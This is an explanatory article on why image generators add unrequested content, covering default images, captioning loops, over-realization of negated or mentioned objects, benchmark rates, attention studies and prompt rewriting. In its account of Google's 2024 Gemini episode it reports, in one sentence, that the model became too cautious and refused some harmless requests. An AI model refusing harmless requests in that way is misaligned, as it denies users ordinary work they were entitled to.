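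The gains suggest that associations cause some of these failures, but we can't tell how many. The substitutes sometimes add helpful details, such as the park in the lion example, which could raise the score without breaking any association. Even with substitutes, many pictures on the harder sets failed. Some of these failures have little to do with association, since the underlying models also struggle to draw exact numbers of things, such as six fingers on a glove.

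### Prompts the model doesn't recognize

A word that the model never learned should add nothing to the picture. In the formula, $p(c \mid x)$ would be the same for every picture, so guidance would have nothing to amplify and the picture would come from the prior alone. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025) gave the commercial generator Midjourney prompts of roughly this kind. They used made-up names, misspelt words, web addresses, strings of letters and Finnish words such as "hevonen" (horse). They favoured prompts that didn't turn up in a search of a public database of 5.8 billion captioned images.

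The researchers made 440 images with version 6.1 and sorted them by eye. Ten pictures kept appearing, with slight variations, in response to unrelated prompts. One was a woman with a bird's head, which they named "Lady-Birdhead". They call such pictures "default images". The term doesn't cover every kind of default, such as a sunset that appears in every beach picture. Most of the ten look like paintings, and many combine people with animals or plants.

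The results repeat partly because every run used the same seed, the number that determines the starting noise. Other seeds produced different pictures, though women's portraits and birds still appeared. The researchers suggest that the model falls back on generic patterns from its training, but they did not test this. A painting of a woman with a bird's head is probably not typical of images on the web, so later stages of training, such as filtering for beauty or learning from votes, may have changed which patterns the model falls back on.

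When the researchers put the unknown words into longer prompts with words that Midjourney recognized, the default images disappeared. A beach prompt should therefore show the associations of "beach" much more than these default images. In a survey of 48 people, average satisfaction with a default image was 2.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for a picture from a prompt the model could interpret. But a picture from a prompt in which "greagoft" had replaced "raven" scored 4.9, even though participants read the version with "raven". The picture looked almost as if a raven could be there, so people may not always notice when a model has filled a gap by itself.

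### Repeating the process a hundred times

One picture may contain only a few small additions. To see what happens when they accumulate, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator to a captioning model. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Details missing from the caption were lost, so the generator filled the gaps from its own associations. The next caption could then mention these new details alongside the original ones.

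The researchers ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, using 100 starting prompts at each of seven settings for how random the captions were. One loop started with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. They sorted the final captions from all the loops into 12 groups, including lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night, and landscapes or animals in dramatic light.

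The phrase "twelve motifs" makes the pictures sound more uniform than they are. The sorting method always produces groups, whether or not the captions have converged, and one group is as broad as domestic scenes and food. Still, the pictures look much more alike than the starting prompts would suggest. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes most of this to "a bias in the dataset", which reflects "what we take pictures of". This fits the account above of photographers and websites, but the experiment didn't vary the training images, so it can't confirm the cause.

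The captioning model may have caused much of the drift. Its instructions were to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which could easily make an ordinary evening sound dramatic. When Hintze and colleagues tried every combination of four image generators and four captioning models, the choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. However, these figures concern only the speed of the drift, and slow and fast loops could both end at the same image, such as a lighthouse.

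Guidance may have contributed too. The main experiment used a guidance strength of 7.5, the generator's usual setting. At that strength, the ideal formula would put a sunset in more than 99.9% of the invented beach pictures after a single round. Hintze and colleagues did not run the loops at other strengths, which would have shown how much of the sameness comes from guidance.

### Golden light over Britain

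Rewilding means letting land return to a wilder state, and in Britain it often produces thorny scrub. In August 2025, Wartmann and Cary, geographers at the University of Aberdeen, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepAI for pictures of what rewilding looks like in Scotland and in England (*Digital nature in the AI era*, 2026). The chatbots mostly produced prettier scenes, with flowers in the foreground, rivers or pools, and deer, ponies or foxes. None of the pictures showed people, buildings, fences or footpaths, and none showed death, decay or predation.

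A news report by The Conversation made the study better known, but it goes further than the paper on two points. It describes golden light playing "across the scenes", whereas Wartmann and Cary mention golden light in two pictures, both by Copilot. It also says the pictures show no wolves, lynx, bears or bison. The paper doesn't list these animals as missing, though its descriptions of the pictures don't contradict the claim. Wild wolves don't live in Britain today, so leaving them out is a choice about how far rewilding might go rather than an obvious mistake.

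Wartmann and Cary compared the chatbots' pictures with 4,667 images from the websites and Instagram accounts of nine British rewilding organisations. The organisations' images were also mostly attractive landscapes with popular animals and few buildings, but some included people, such as volunteers, schoolchildren and hikers. The chatbots' pictures showed no people. Guidance could produce this difference by strengthening a tendency towards landscapes without people until none appear.

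But there were only eight pictures, two from each chatbot. We also don't know whether any of the models learned from these organisations' websites, or whether Copilot's golden light came from a rewritten prompt. When ChatGPT was asked why its picture of England had no people, it replied that rewilding images usually focus on landscapes and wildlife. That is plausible, but it may not be the actual reason.

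None of these studies measures how often a beach prompt produces a sunset. The closest they come to counting evening light is the two golden pictures from Copilot, and neither shows a beach. The 2.2% that Li and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a share of all the pictures in their test, so it doesn't give a rate for beaches. It does suggest that this model has no strong general tendency to add sunsets. For now, the belief that generators tend to add sunsets to beaches rests on casual observation, and people are more likely to remember the sunsets than the plain afternoons.

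This would not be hard to measure with an open model. Someone could generate several hundred pictures from the prompt "a beach", each from different noise, at each of several guidance strengths. If sunsets are typical of the caption, their share should rise as guidance gets stronger. If the share is already high without guidance and stays about the same, guidance doesn't explain the model's tendency to produce sunsets, and the next step would be to check whether it also adds them to pictures of mountains and car parks.

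## Things mentioned but not meant to be drawn

Image generators tend to draw whatever a prompt names, so the prompt "a beach without a sunset" can still produce a sunset. The word "beach" may also contribute through its association with sunsets.

Over-realization means drawing something the prompt mentions in a way the prompt does not call for. For example, a tiger may appear in a picture of a coach "as fierce as a tiger", though the prompt named the tiger only to describe the coach. Nobody asked for a tiger in the scene, so it is an addition, just as an unmentioned boat would be in a picture of "a beach". Some over-realizations are not additions, because the user wanted the thing and the picture only shows it in the wrong way.

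Much of the evidence comes from *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, by Jiahao Huang and colleagues. The title refers to Chekhov's advice that a pistol on the wall in the first act should go off in the next. They borrow an idea from linguistics, that a sentence can describe a scene and also, alongside it, things that someone denies, imagines or uses as a comparison. A generator should draw only the scene. They list four situations in which it may draw too much:

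| Situation | Prompt | What the generator drew |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "a bath room with sinks and mirrors, no horse anywhere in the scene" | A horse |
| A character's thoughts | Maya is afraid because she believes there is a tiger at the ridge | A real tiger |
| Comparison | "His vest is as green as a cucumber" | A cucumber on the man's head |
| Hidden viewpoint | Tom is reading a letter that says "I miss you" | The written side of the letter, turned towards the viewer |

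The correct picture depends on the situation. The horse should not appear at all, but Maya's tiger could appear in a thought bubble, and we could read Tom's letter if the picture were drawn from over his shoulder.

Huang and colleagues also separate disruptive cases from silent ones. In a disruptive case, the thing mentioned spoils the scene, as when the coach gets a tiger's head. In a silent case, it appears but the picture still makes sense, as when the team's banner has a tiger on it, and a viewer who hadn't read the prompt would notice nothing odd. The researchers treat silent cases as a warning rather than an error. When an open model produced a silent case, they looked at a second picture made from the same prompt with different noise. It was disruptive 33% of the time and silent again 57% of the time. With comparisons, only 5% of the second pictures were disruptive.

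### How often it happens

The researchers' benchmark, OverReal, has 698 prompts, of which 200 contain a negation, 75 a character's thoughts, 237 a comparison and 186 a hidden viewpoint. This table gives the share of pictures with over-realization of either kind, for three commercial systems and then five open ones:

| System | Negation | Thoughts | Comparison | Hidden viewpoint | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
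| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 61% | 51% | 69% | 43% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12% | 56% | 41% | 95% | 49% |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 8% | 53% | 32% | 83% | 41% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 73% | 39% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 89% | 62% | 89% | 73% |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 86% | 45% | 81% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 87% | 40% | 78% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 84% | 61% | 76% | 68% |

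The figures for single situations have margins of error of up to 13 percentage points. The commercial systems do much better than the open ones on negation, but no better on hidden viewpoints. If we count only disruptive cases, the rates fall to between 7% and 28% for comparisons but stay at 54% or more for hidden viewpoints.

To check that the mention was responsible, Huang and colleagues replaced the word with a blank and generated new pictures. The thing then appeared in at most 9% of pictures for any combination of system and situation. This is good evidence that the word causes the thing to appear, because they changed nothing else.

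The rates of 41% to 73% need more caution because of how the prompts were chosen. People wrote the prompts for thoughts, comparisons and hidden viewpoints by hand, had Gemini make three pictures from each, and kept a prompt only if at least one picture over-realized its target. Most of the prompts had therefore already produced the error being measured. This may have raised Nano Banana's rate in particular, since it is a Gemini model. It has the highest rate of the eight models on these hidden-viewpoint prompts, but only the sixth highest on prompts chosen without this test.

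A language model, Claude Opus 5, also did most of the labelling. Its agreement with human labels on whether a picture over-realizes was κ = 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, compared with 0.75 between two people. Its agreement fell to 0.58 when it had to choose among all four labels (disruptive, silent, and two kinds of correct picture), so the totals are more reliable than the split between disruptive and silent.

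The rates for hidden viewpoints also depend on a debatable assumption about what users want. A user who spells out the words of a letter may well want to read them in the picture, even if that means Tom holds the page the wrong way round.

To avoid this selection, Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts at random from two public collections written by real users. Only 202 fitted any of the four situations, and 11 of those involved thoughts or hidden viewpoints, so they searched the collections and added 195 more of these. On the resulting 397 prompts, the eight systems together over-realized 60% of the negations, 51% of the thoughts, 28% of the comparisons and 80% of the hidden viewpoints. One of the researchers then relabelled 202 pictures by hand. Correcting for the labelling errors this revealed lowers the rates to 51%, 42%, 26% and 68%.

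The fault is common on ordinary prompts of these kinds, but such prompts make up only about 2% of the random sample, so over-realization probably can't explain most of the additions people see. The true share may be somewhat higher, since a hidden viewpoint can arise without a telltale word whenever someone in the scene reads or looks at a screen.

### Negation is not solved

GPT-Image-1.5 failed on only 2% of OverReal's negation prompts, but these are easier than many real ones because most exclude something that wouldn't be there anyway, like the horse in the bathroom. Real users more often want to remove a feature of the subject, with phrases such as "no nose" or "without laces". Every system failed on at least 28% of real users' negations.

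*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested features and positions rather than whole objects. It paired prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and counted an image as correct only if it also contained the cup. Across eleven generators, requests involving a single colour succeeded 85.0% of the time when positive and 31.3% when negated. A generator that ignored the whole phrase "non-red" should usually pass the negated version, since most colours are not red. The low score suggests that the word "red" makes red cups more likely even after "non-". A prompt for just "a cup" would have settled this, but the researchers left that control for future work.

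Of all the requirements that the generators failed, positive and negated together, 41.5% were cases where the picture showed something the prompt had forbidden. Some of the other failures were due to missing or extra objects. Negation reduced accuracy less for position than for colour. For "near" and "far from", accuracy was 45.8% when positive and 43.2% when negated, though it had less room to fall because it was already low without negation. A detection program scored the pictures, and its agreement with people was κ = 0.72.

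*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) found that generators often drew things they were told to leave out, but found almost no sign of them inverting the instruction, such as drawing a lamp only when told not to. The study used pairs of prompts, one asking for something and one negating it, and had people judge 600 pairs of pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The negated thing was visible in 87.3% of the pictures that should have lacked it. It appeared under the negation but not under the request in only three of the 600 pairs.

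The researchers also scored six generators automatically. Each score is how strongly the thing appears when requested minus how strongly it appears when negated, so a perfect generator would get 1. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. Both scores are very low, but this is partly due to the scoring programs, whose agreement with people was only κ = 0.09 when sorting picture pairs into types of failure. The gap between the systems is more informative than either score, and it matches OverReal's finding that the best commercial systems handle negation better than open ones.

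### What happens to the word inside the model

Huang and colleagues suspected that, during generation, the word "tiger" gets almost the same weight, or attention, when a prompt only mentions a tiger as when it requests one. They measured this attention in FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image.

They first wrote a second version of each prompt that does request the thing. "His vest is as green as a cucumber" became "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". They generated both versions from the same starting noise and recorded what share of the picture's attention to the text went to each word. (Strictly, they measured tokens, the pieces into which the encoder splits words.)

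In FLUX.1-dev, the word for a thing that was only mentioned received 0.83 times as much attention as the same word did when the thing was requested. In the other two models, it received 0.90 times as much. Cue words such as "no", "imagines" and "like", which signal that the thing is not part of the scene, received only 0.60 to 0.76 times as much attention as an ordinary word.

Finally, they compared these shares with the pictures. In FLUX.1-dev, the over-realization rate was 44% where the word for the thing got the least attention and 77% where it got the most. The rate fell from 60% to 25% as the cue words' share rose. The other two models showed the same pattern, though their rates fell less as the cue words' share rose.

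This fits the suspicion, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers never changed the attention while keeping the prompt fixed. The influence could also run the other way, because once a cucumber starts to emerge from the noise, that part of the picture may draw more heavily on the word "cucumber". Or some prompts may be harder, and that difficulty may cause both the unusual share of attention and the bad picture.

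Low attention to "no" doesn't prove that the model misses the negation, because the text encoder has already mixed information from the whole sentence into the numbers for each word. The numbers for "horse" in "no horse" therefore differ from those in "a horse". Huang and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that was given only the numbers for the word naming the thing. For negation, thoughts and comparisons, the probe distinguished the original prompt from a version that asked for the thing 81% to 100% of the time, depending on the encoder. For hidden viewpoints, its accuracy was 53% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

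Qwen-Image's encoder is also a language model that can answer questions. When asked whether the thing mentioned would be visible in a picture of the original prompt, it correctly answered no for every negation, 75% of the thoughts and 84% of the comparisons. Yet Qwen-Image still draws the thing for most of these prompts. The information that it should be left out seems to reach the image model, which doesn't use it well. With hidden viewpoints, the information may not reach the image model at all.

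### Scores that prefer the wrong picture

Developers often compare generators with automatic scores, most of which don't penalize over-realization. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, while PickScore and HPSv2 are meant to predict which picture people would choose. Huang and colleagues tested these scores on pairs of pictures that an open model had made from the same prompt with different noise. In each pair, one picture was correct and the other over-realized something. Each score was higher for the over-realized picture in 64% to 66% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

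The effect comes from disruptive cases, where the three scores rated the wrong picture higher 69% to 72% of the time. In silent cases, they were right about half the time. We would expect this from a score that rewards a picture for containing whatever the prompt names, since a whole tiger in the middle of the picture is easier to detect than a small one on a banner.

VQAScore, which asks a model whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, chose the wrong picture in 5% of the negation pairs but 75% of the comparison pairs. Claude Opus 5, when asked to rate how well a picture matched its prompt, chose the wrong picture in 12% of all pairs. Some of that advantage may be circular, because Claude Opus 5 had also labelled which pictures were correct.

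### Leaving the word out

If the word itself causes the problem, removing it should help. Huang and colleagues tested this by running the prompts through two rewriters, one from the Qwen team and Ideogram's Magic Prompt, and giving the results to the five open models. Magic Prompt eliminated 58% of the over-realizations across negation, thoughts and comparisons combined, and the Qwen rewriter eliminated 21%.

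When a prompt said to leave something out, Magic Prompt removed the word for it 95% of the time, so the prompt for a bathroom without a horse no longer mentioned a horse. Over-realization of negations fell to 11% or less in every model. The Qwen rewriter always kept the word and almost always added a statement that the thing is absent. With this rewriter, Qwen-Image's over-realization of negations rose from 64% to 81%.

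Across all four situations, the rate depended heavily on what the rewritten prompt did with the word:

| What the rewritten prompt did | Over-realization rate |
|---|---|
| Dropped the word | 2% |
| Said that the thing is absent | 38% |
| Mentioned it without asking for it | 60% |
| Asked for it to be visible | 84% |

The rewriters chose which words to drop, so these four rates come from different prompts. But the difference also holds within a single situation. For thoughts, the rate was 4% when the rewriter dropped the word and 71% when it kept the word as a mere mention.

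Saying that a thing is absent works less well than not mentioning it, because image models are bad at acting on the word "no". But leaving the thing out requires the rewriter to recognize that it shouldn't appear, and with hidden viewpoints neither rewriter did this very often. They still mentioned the thing in nearly all of these prompts and described it as visible in about half. The Qwen rewriter made the results for hidden viewpoints worse in all five models.

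In another test, the researchers took prompts about thoughts and comparisons and added a sentence ruling out the thing mentioned, such as "No tiger should appear in the image". For thoughts, the share of GPT-Image-1.5's pictures that still showed the thing fell from 89% to 14%, while the share for the five open models barely changed, from 86% to 85%. For comparisons, the open models' share rose from 54% to 66%. "A beach without a sunset" may therefore be a reasonable prompt for GPT-Image-1.5 but a poor one for FLUX.1-dev.

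### What users and developers can do

Users can leave the word out themselves. On its help page *Fix Common Problems*, Ideogram warns that "a man without a beard" can produce a beard, and suggests describing what would be there instead, such as "an empty room with chairs neatly arranged" rather than "No people in the room". For the beach, this would mean asking for a grey sky at midday. Ideogram gives no success rates, but the rewriter experiment suggests that the advice is good.

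Some generators also have a separate box for a negative prompt, which lists what to avoid. It usually works through guidance. In the earlier formula, the program replaces the prediction without a prompt by a prediction for the negative prompt $n$:

$$\hat v = v(n) + w\,\big(v(c) - v(n)\big)$$

When a user types "sunset" in the negative prompt box, the model predicts a sunset as it would for any request, and the program steers the image away from that prediction. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that the model therefore doesn't have to interpret a negation.

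In the invented collection of beach pictures, 24% show a sunset, and ideal guidance at strength 3 would raise that to 92%. Suppose a sunset image is 12 times as likely as another image to have the caption "sunset", but only 6 times as likely to have the caption "beach". With "sunset" as the negative prompt, each increase of 1 in $w$ would multiply the odds of a sunset by 6/12 instead of 6, and at strength 3 the share would fall to about 7%. At $w = 1$ the two $v(n)$ terms cancel and the negative prompt has no effect, so it can't help a model that runs without guidance.

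Real guidance follows this ideal only loosely, and a negative prompt of "sunset" also steers the image away from other things typical of sunset pictures, such as warm colours. A more basic problem is that users have to know what to list. Few people who write "as fierce as a tiger" would think to put "tiger" in the negative prompt box before seeing the first picture. Ideogram offers the box for version 3.0, but its app has none for versions 4.0 and 4.5.

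Developers have also tried to train text encoders to understand negation better. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one of these, NegationCLIP. Accuracy on their whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the margin of error. The two versions ran at different guidance strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. But we would expect a small gain if the image model makes poor use of the information the encoder already provides.

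*SpaceVLM* (2025) removes the negated concept from the encoder's output and reports up to 37% higher accuracy on 107 negated prompts. This resembles dropping the word more than teaching a model what "no" means. The test used GALIP, an older type of generator that receives the whole prompt as a single list of numbers. The method doesn't yet cover generators like Stable Diffusion, which receive separate numbers for each token.

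### When features leak between objects

When a prompt requests two things, the generator sometimes gives one of them features of the other, which *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2026) calls semantic leakage. When FLUX.1-dev drew "A cow and a horse in a farm", the horse's ears and mouth took on features of the cow. Both animals belong in the picture, but nobody asked for the horse to look partly like a cow.

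DeLeaker changes attention as the model generates the picture. It uses the attention in the early steps to find which parts of the picture belong to the cow and which to the horse. It then stops each animal's region from drawing on the other animal's word. It also cuts the strongest links between the two regions but leaves the weaker ones, which the animals may need to interact, for example when the prompt says they are hugging. Finally, it strengthens the link between each animal and its own word.

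Ventura and colleagues tested this on 1,130 pictures in which people had confirmed leakage, mostly of similar-looking animals. DeLeaker reduced leakage more than every method they compared it with, according to both an automatic judge and human raters, and it also worked on a second model, SANA. Because every test picture already had leakage, the results don't show how common it is.

The experiment provides causal evidence that the attention measurements in OverReal lack. It kept the prompt and starting noise the same and changed only the attention, so attention must have some effect on which features appear where. That makes it more plausible that attention also contributes to over-realization. But DeLeaker would probably not remove the coach's tiger, because it strengthens the link between each named thing and its region of the picture. A similar experiment could instead weaken the link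 to "tiger" and count how many tigers remain.

Leakage can also begin before the image model starts. *Follow the Flow* (2025) traces some cases to the text encoder, where one item in the prompt changes the encoding of another. Its remedy encodes the misread item separately with its own description, such as "standing zebra", and puts the result back into the prompt's encoding. After this change, leakage remained in 20% of the test prompts with FLUX.1-dev and 14% with the faster FLUX.1-schnell.

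## Additions made by rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriters more often add things to a picture than keep them out, though Ideogram's Magic Prompt kept a horse out by removing the mention of it from a prompt for a bathroom without a horse. When a rewriter adds something, the image model draws it because it is in the prompt, so we learn little about the image model from these additions.

### Why developers rewrite prompts

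The usual rationale for rewriting prompts comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on DALL·E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues complain that captions on the web tend to leave out details such as the sink in a kitchen or the colours and positions of things. They trained a captioning model to describe pictures at length and ran it on their training images. For one photograph, a short caption reads "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The long one mentions "a serene and relaxing ambiance" and lamps that add "a touch of sophistication". Long captions can therefore add a promotional tone along with the extra facts.

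Betker and colleagues trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture of 95% long captions and 5% original ones. An image model adapts to even trivial features of its captions' form. If every caption began with a space, for example, the model would work badly on prompts that didn't. By the same reasoning, a model trained on paragraphs should work badly on two-word prompts, so they had GPT-4 expand short prompts into text like the long captions.

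Their experiments give this reasoning mixed support. They trained three models on the same images, one with the original captions, one with 95% short synthetic captions, and one with 95% long synthetic captions. When they tested with original web captions, the model trained on long captions scored slightly better than the one trained on the originals. If unfamiliar, shorter text were a serious handicap, we would expect it to score worse. However, a web caption may still contain more detail than "a beach".

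The better evidence comes from DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. A version of GPT-4 that can read images judged whether each picture was correct for the original prompt:

| System | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL·E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL·E 3 gained 10.6 points and the others about 4, which fits the idea that a model trained on long captions benefits most from long prompts. But the three systems differ in many other ways, and GPT-4 did more than lengthen the prompts. For example, it changed one that began "A smafml vessef epropoeilled on watvewr" to describe a small vessel propelled on water, a correction that would help any image model.

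These scores also can't show whether the rewriter added anything unwanted, because the judge had instructions to ignore objects that the prompt didn't mention. People who compared how well DALL·E 3 and its competitors followed prompts saw the expanded prompt instead of the original, so a boat that GPT-4 had invented would have counted in a picture's favour.

### What a rewrite adds to "a beach"

Suppose a rewriter turns "a beach" into "a wide sandy beach at golden hour, warm light on wet sand, a small sailing boat offshore, footprints leading to the water, peaceful mood" (an invented example). The categories from earlier apply to each part:

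| Part of the rewrite | Category, judged by the user's prompt |
|---|---|
| Beach | Stated |
| Water, wet sand | Implied |
| Wide, sandy (not narrow or pebbly) | Forced choice |
| Golden hour, warm light | Forced choice |
| Sailing boat | Addition |
| Footprints | Addition |
| Peaceful mood | Nothing to draw, but it affects the other choices |

A picture that shows all of this has two additions compared with the user's prompt, but none compared with the rewrite. The sunset is still a forced choice, but the rewriter makes it before the image model starts. An image model that would have drawn a low sun in 24% of attempts now has an instruction to draw one every time.

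The instructions that Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4 make results like this likely. They describe the users as people "looking to create detailed, amazing images" and require a description of 15 to 80 words, so "a beach" needs at least 13 more words. In one of the sample rewrites they include, "draw a frog playing dominoes" becomes a frog in a jacket and jeans, playing against an elderly raccoon at a table in a forest. The original prompt arguably implies an opponent, but it doesn't specify which animal.

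In another sample, the rewrite turns "a man holding a sword" into a pale figure with long white hair, whose blade glows blue in a dark forest. The imaginary user then replies "make the light red". The rewrite introduced the light, but the user's reply makes it part of the request. Additions are harder to count in a conversation because users can adopt them in this way.

### What the companies document

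OpenAI's chat models still rewrite prompts when users make pictures through them. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, this happens automatically "for improved performance". In the guide's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt resolves an ambiguity by giving the scarf to the otter. It also adds details that don't clarify the request, describing both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifying a "warm, heartwarming style".

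Google's prompt rewriter is on by default for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* warns that turning it off may make pictures worse and less faithful to the prompt. It also gives two rewrites of a request for a Van Gogh-style oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. Both add a white shirt, a bow tie, a background of blue, green and yellow, and dramatic light. The shirt and tie are reasonable readings of "formal clothes". The painting needed some kind of light, and the rewriter chose dramatic light both times, so a rewriter can have defaults of its own, although two samples are too few to show how strong they are.

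Other published rewrites also tend to add atmosphere. GPT-4 put the misspelt vessel on a serene lake under a vibrant sky, with a warm glow on the water and birds overhead, a scene close to the sunset over the beach. In OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, the prompt "An infinite, uniform grid of tessellated cubes" gains reflected light and an isometric perspective. The rewrite also calls the cubes "painted carefully" and the result "a digitally rendered image", which is at best confusing. Companies chose these examples for their documentation, so they show what rewriters do but not how often they do it.

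Like the Qwen team's rewriter, Magic Prompt can add details that the user left out. Ideogram lists it among the possible causes of unwanted objects, people and text, and advises users to turn it off if it keeps adding things.

### When the developer wants the addition

In those examples, the language model chooses most of the details. A developer can also decide in advance to add certain content to certain prompts. These additions follow a policy, so they are separate from taste.

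In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving race or sex, such as "firefighter". Its stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The announcement didn't explain the method, but users soon tested it with unfinished prompts such as "a person holding a sign that says". Some of the signs in the resulting pictures read "black" or "female", which strongly suggests that the system was adding such words to the end of the prompt. Critics objected that this hid the bias without changing the model itself.

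Google's Gemini chatbot caused a much larger dispute in February 2024. It drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War, and people of colour as founders of the United States. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Conservative critics accused Google of bias against white people, and others objected mainly to the historical errors.

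The two cases differ under the illustrator test. A firefighter has to have some sex and skin colour, so these are forced choices, and OpenAI was trying to change how often the model picked each sex and skin colour. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" leaves much less open, so many of Gemini's pictures contradicted what it implied.

Raghavan's post does not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model or both, so the Gemini episode may not be a case of rewriting. Either way, Google intended the variety, so the pictures are not evidence that the image model preferred it. OpenAI probably added words to DALL·E 2 prompts because the model did not already draw a wide range of people, which suggests, if anything, that the model favored less variety.

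### Finding where an addition came from

The rewritten prompt shows whether the rewriter asked for a sunset, for example by mentioning golden hour. But the image model might have drawn one anyway, so finding out whether the rewriter is responsible also requires comparing many pictures made with rewriting on to many made by sending "a beach" directly.

For example, suppose 60% of the rewrites mention evening light. The image model draws a sunset for 95% of those and for 20% of the others (all invented numbers). With rewriting on, the share of sunsets is

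$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.65.$$

If the share is 24% with rewriting off, the rewriter has added 41 percentage points, and the remaining 24 need another explanation, such as associations from captions. With 200 pictures in each condition, each share has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so this difference would be clear, but a comparison of only two or three pictures would be almost useless.

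The pictures should come from many rewrites as well as many seeds. Google's rewriter wrote a new text for each raccoon, and 200 pictures generated from one text would show only the effects of that text. It also helps to delete "at golden hour" from the rewrites and generate the pictures again. If sunsets still appear, something else in the rewrite, perhaps the peaceful mood, may be producing them.

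A picture made without rewriting isn't a neutral baseline, though, because the prompt is much shorter than most of the captions the image model was trained on. The model may choose the light differently when a longer prompt specifies everything else. One test would be to write a longer beach prompt that never mentions light or weather and count how many of the resulting pictures show a sunset.

Not every system allows the whole test:

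| System | Can you read the rewrite? | Can you switch rewriting off? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, an open model | Yes | Yes |
| Ideogram | Yes | Yes |
| Google's Imagen 3 and 4 | Only if the prompt has fewer than 30 words | Yes |
| DALL·E 3 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's current image models, through a chat model | Yes | Only by calling the image model directly |
| OpenAI's current image models, called directly | No | Unclear |

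The last two rows need some explanation. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, developers can either send a prompt straight to the image model or go through a chat model, which then calls the image model. The direct route skips the chat model and its revision of the prompt. But OpenAI's *Create image*, the reference page for that route, mentions an option called "prompt_rewriter" without explaining it. It also says that current image models don't return a revised prompt, so some rewriting may happen on the direct route too, where nobody outside OpenAI can read it. DALL·E 3 is of limited use for new tests because OpenAI retired it in May 2026.

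### Testing the road sign

The first step isn't possible for the sign that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", because only Scott's own prompt is public. If a chat model revised that prompt, the revision might have included the sign, or it might have said only that the scene should be funny.

The other steps are still possible. OpenAI's reference page lists a version of gpt-image-2 dated 21 April 2026, the same date as the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, so the two are probably the same model. Someone could send it Scott's prompt a few hundred times directly and a few hundred times through the chat model, then count the pictures with lettering in each set. If joke signs were common only through the chat model, the revised prompts should show why. If they were equally common in both sets, the chat model's revisions would probably not be the cause.

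Planning complicates the second result. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the model plans the composition before generating a picture. The plan could add a sign even if no separate rewriter had changed the prompt, and users would have no text to inspect. In such a system, it is hard to separate prompt rewriting from image generation.

A newer OpenAI model also added lettering that nobody requested, as in Scott's picture. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* gives a prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. The prompt doesn't ask for any words, but the pictures include the word "CHAMPIONS". OpenAI made one picture at each of three settings for how much the model plans. At the low and medium settings, the word is on a large banner in front of the team, and at the high setting it is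 on a sign in the stands. More planning didn't remove the lettering in these pictures, but even the low setting may involve some planning, and one picture per setting is far too few to identify a cause.

Repeating the test could show how often the model adds a joke and whether the chat model makes jokes more likely, but it couldn't recover the plan or revised prompt behind Scott's picture.

### Whether users want the extra detail

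Rewriting is easiest to justify for people who write short prompts and have no particular picture in mind. Someone who types "a beach" for a party invitation may like the added golden light. Rewriting can also make a picture more faithful to the prompt, as with the misspelt vessel and the prompts where Magic Prompt removed an unwanted word.

Prompt rewriting works badly for users who want a plain image. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer found one picture beautiful "but too much". The developer sent the prompt again, adding "Do not revise my prompt", but the system still revised it. Another user quoted OpenAI's documentation, which gave two reasons for rewriting, safety and extra detail. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that GPT-4 wrote the image model's prompts in ChatGPT, so users couldn't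 avoid rewriting there either. A developer who accepts the safety reason could still want to refuse additions such as birds and a warm glow, but DALL·E 3 used one rewriter for both purposes, and users couldn't turn it off.

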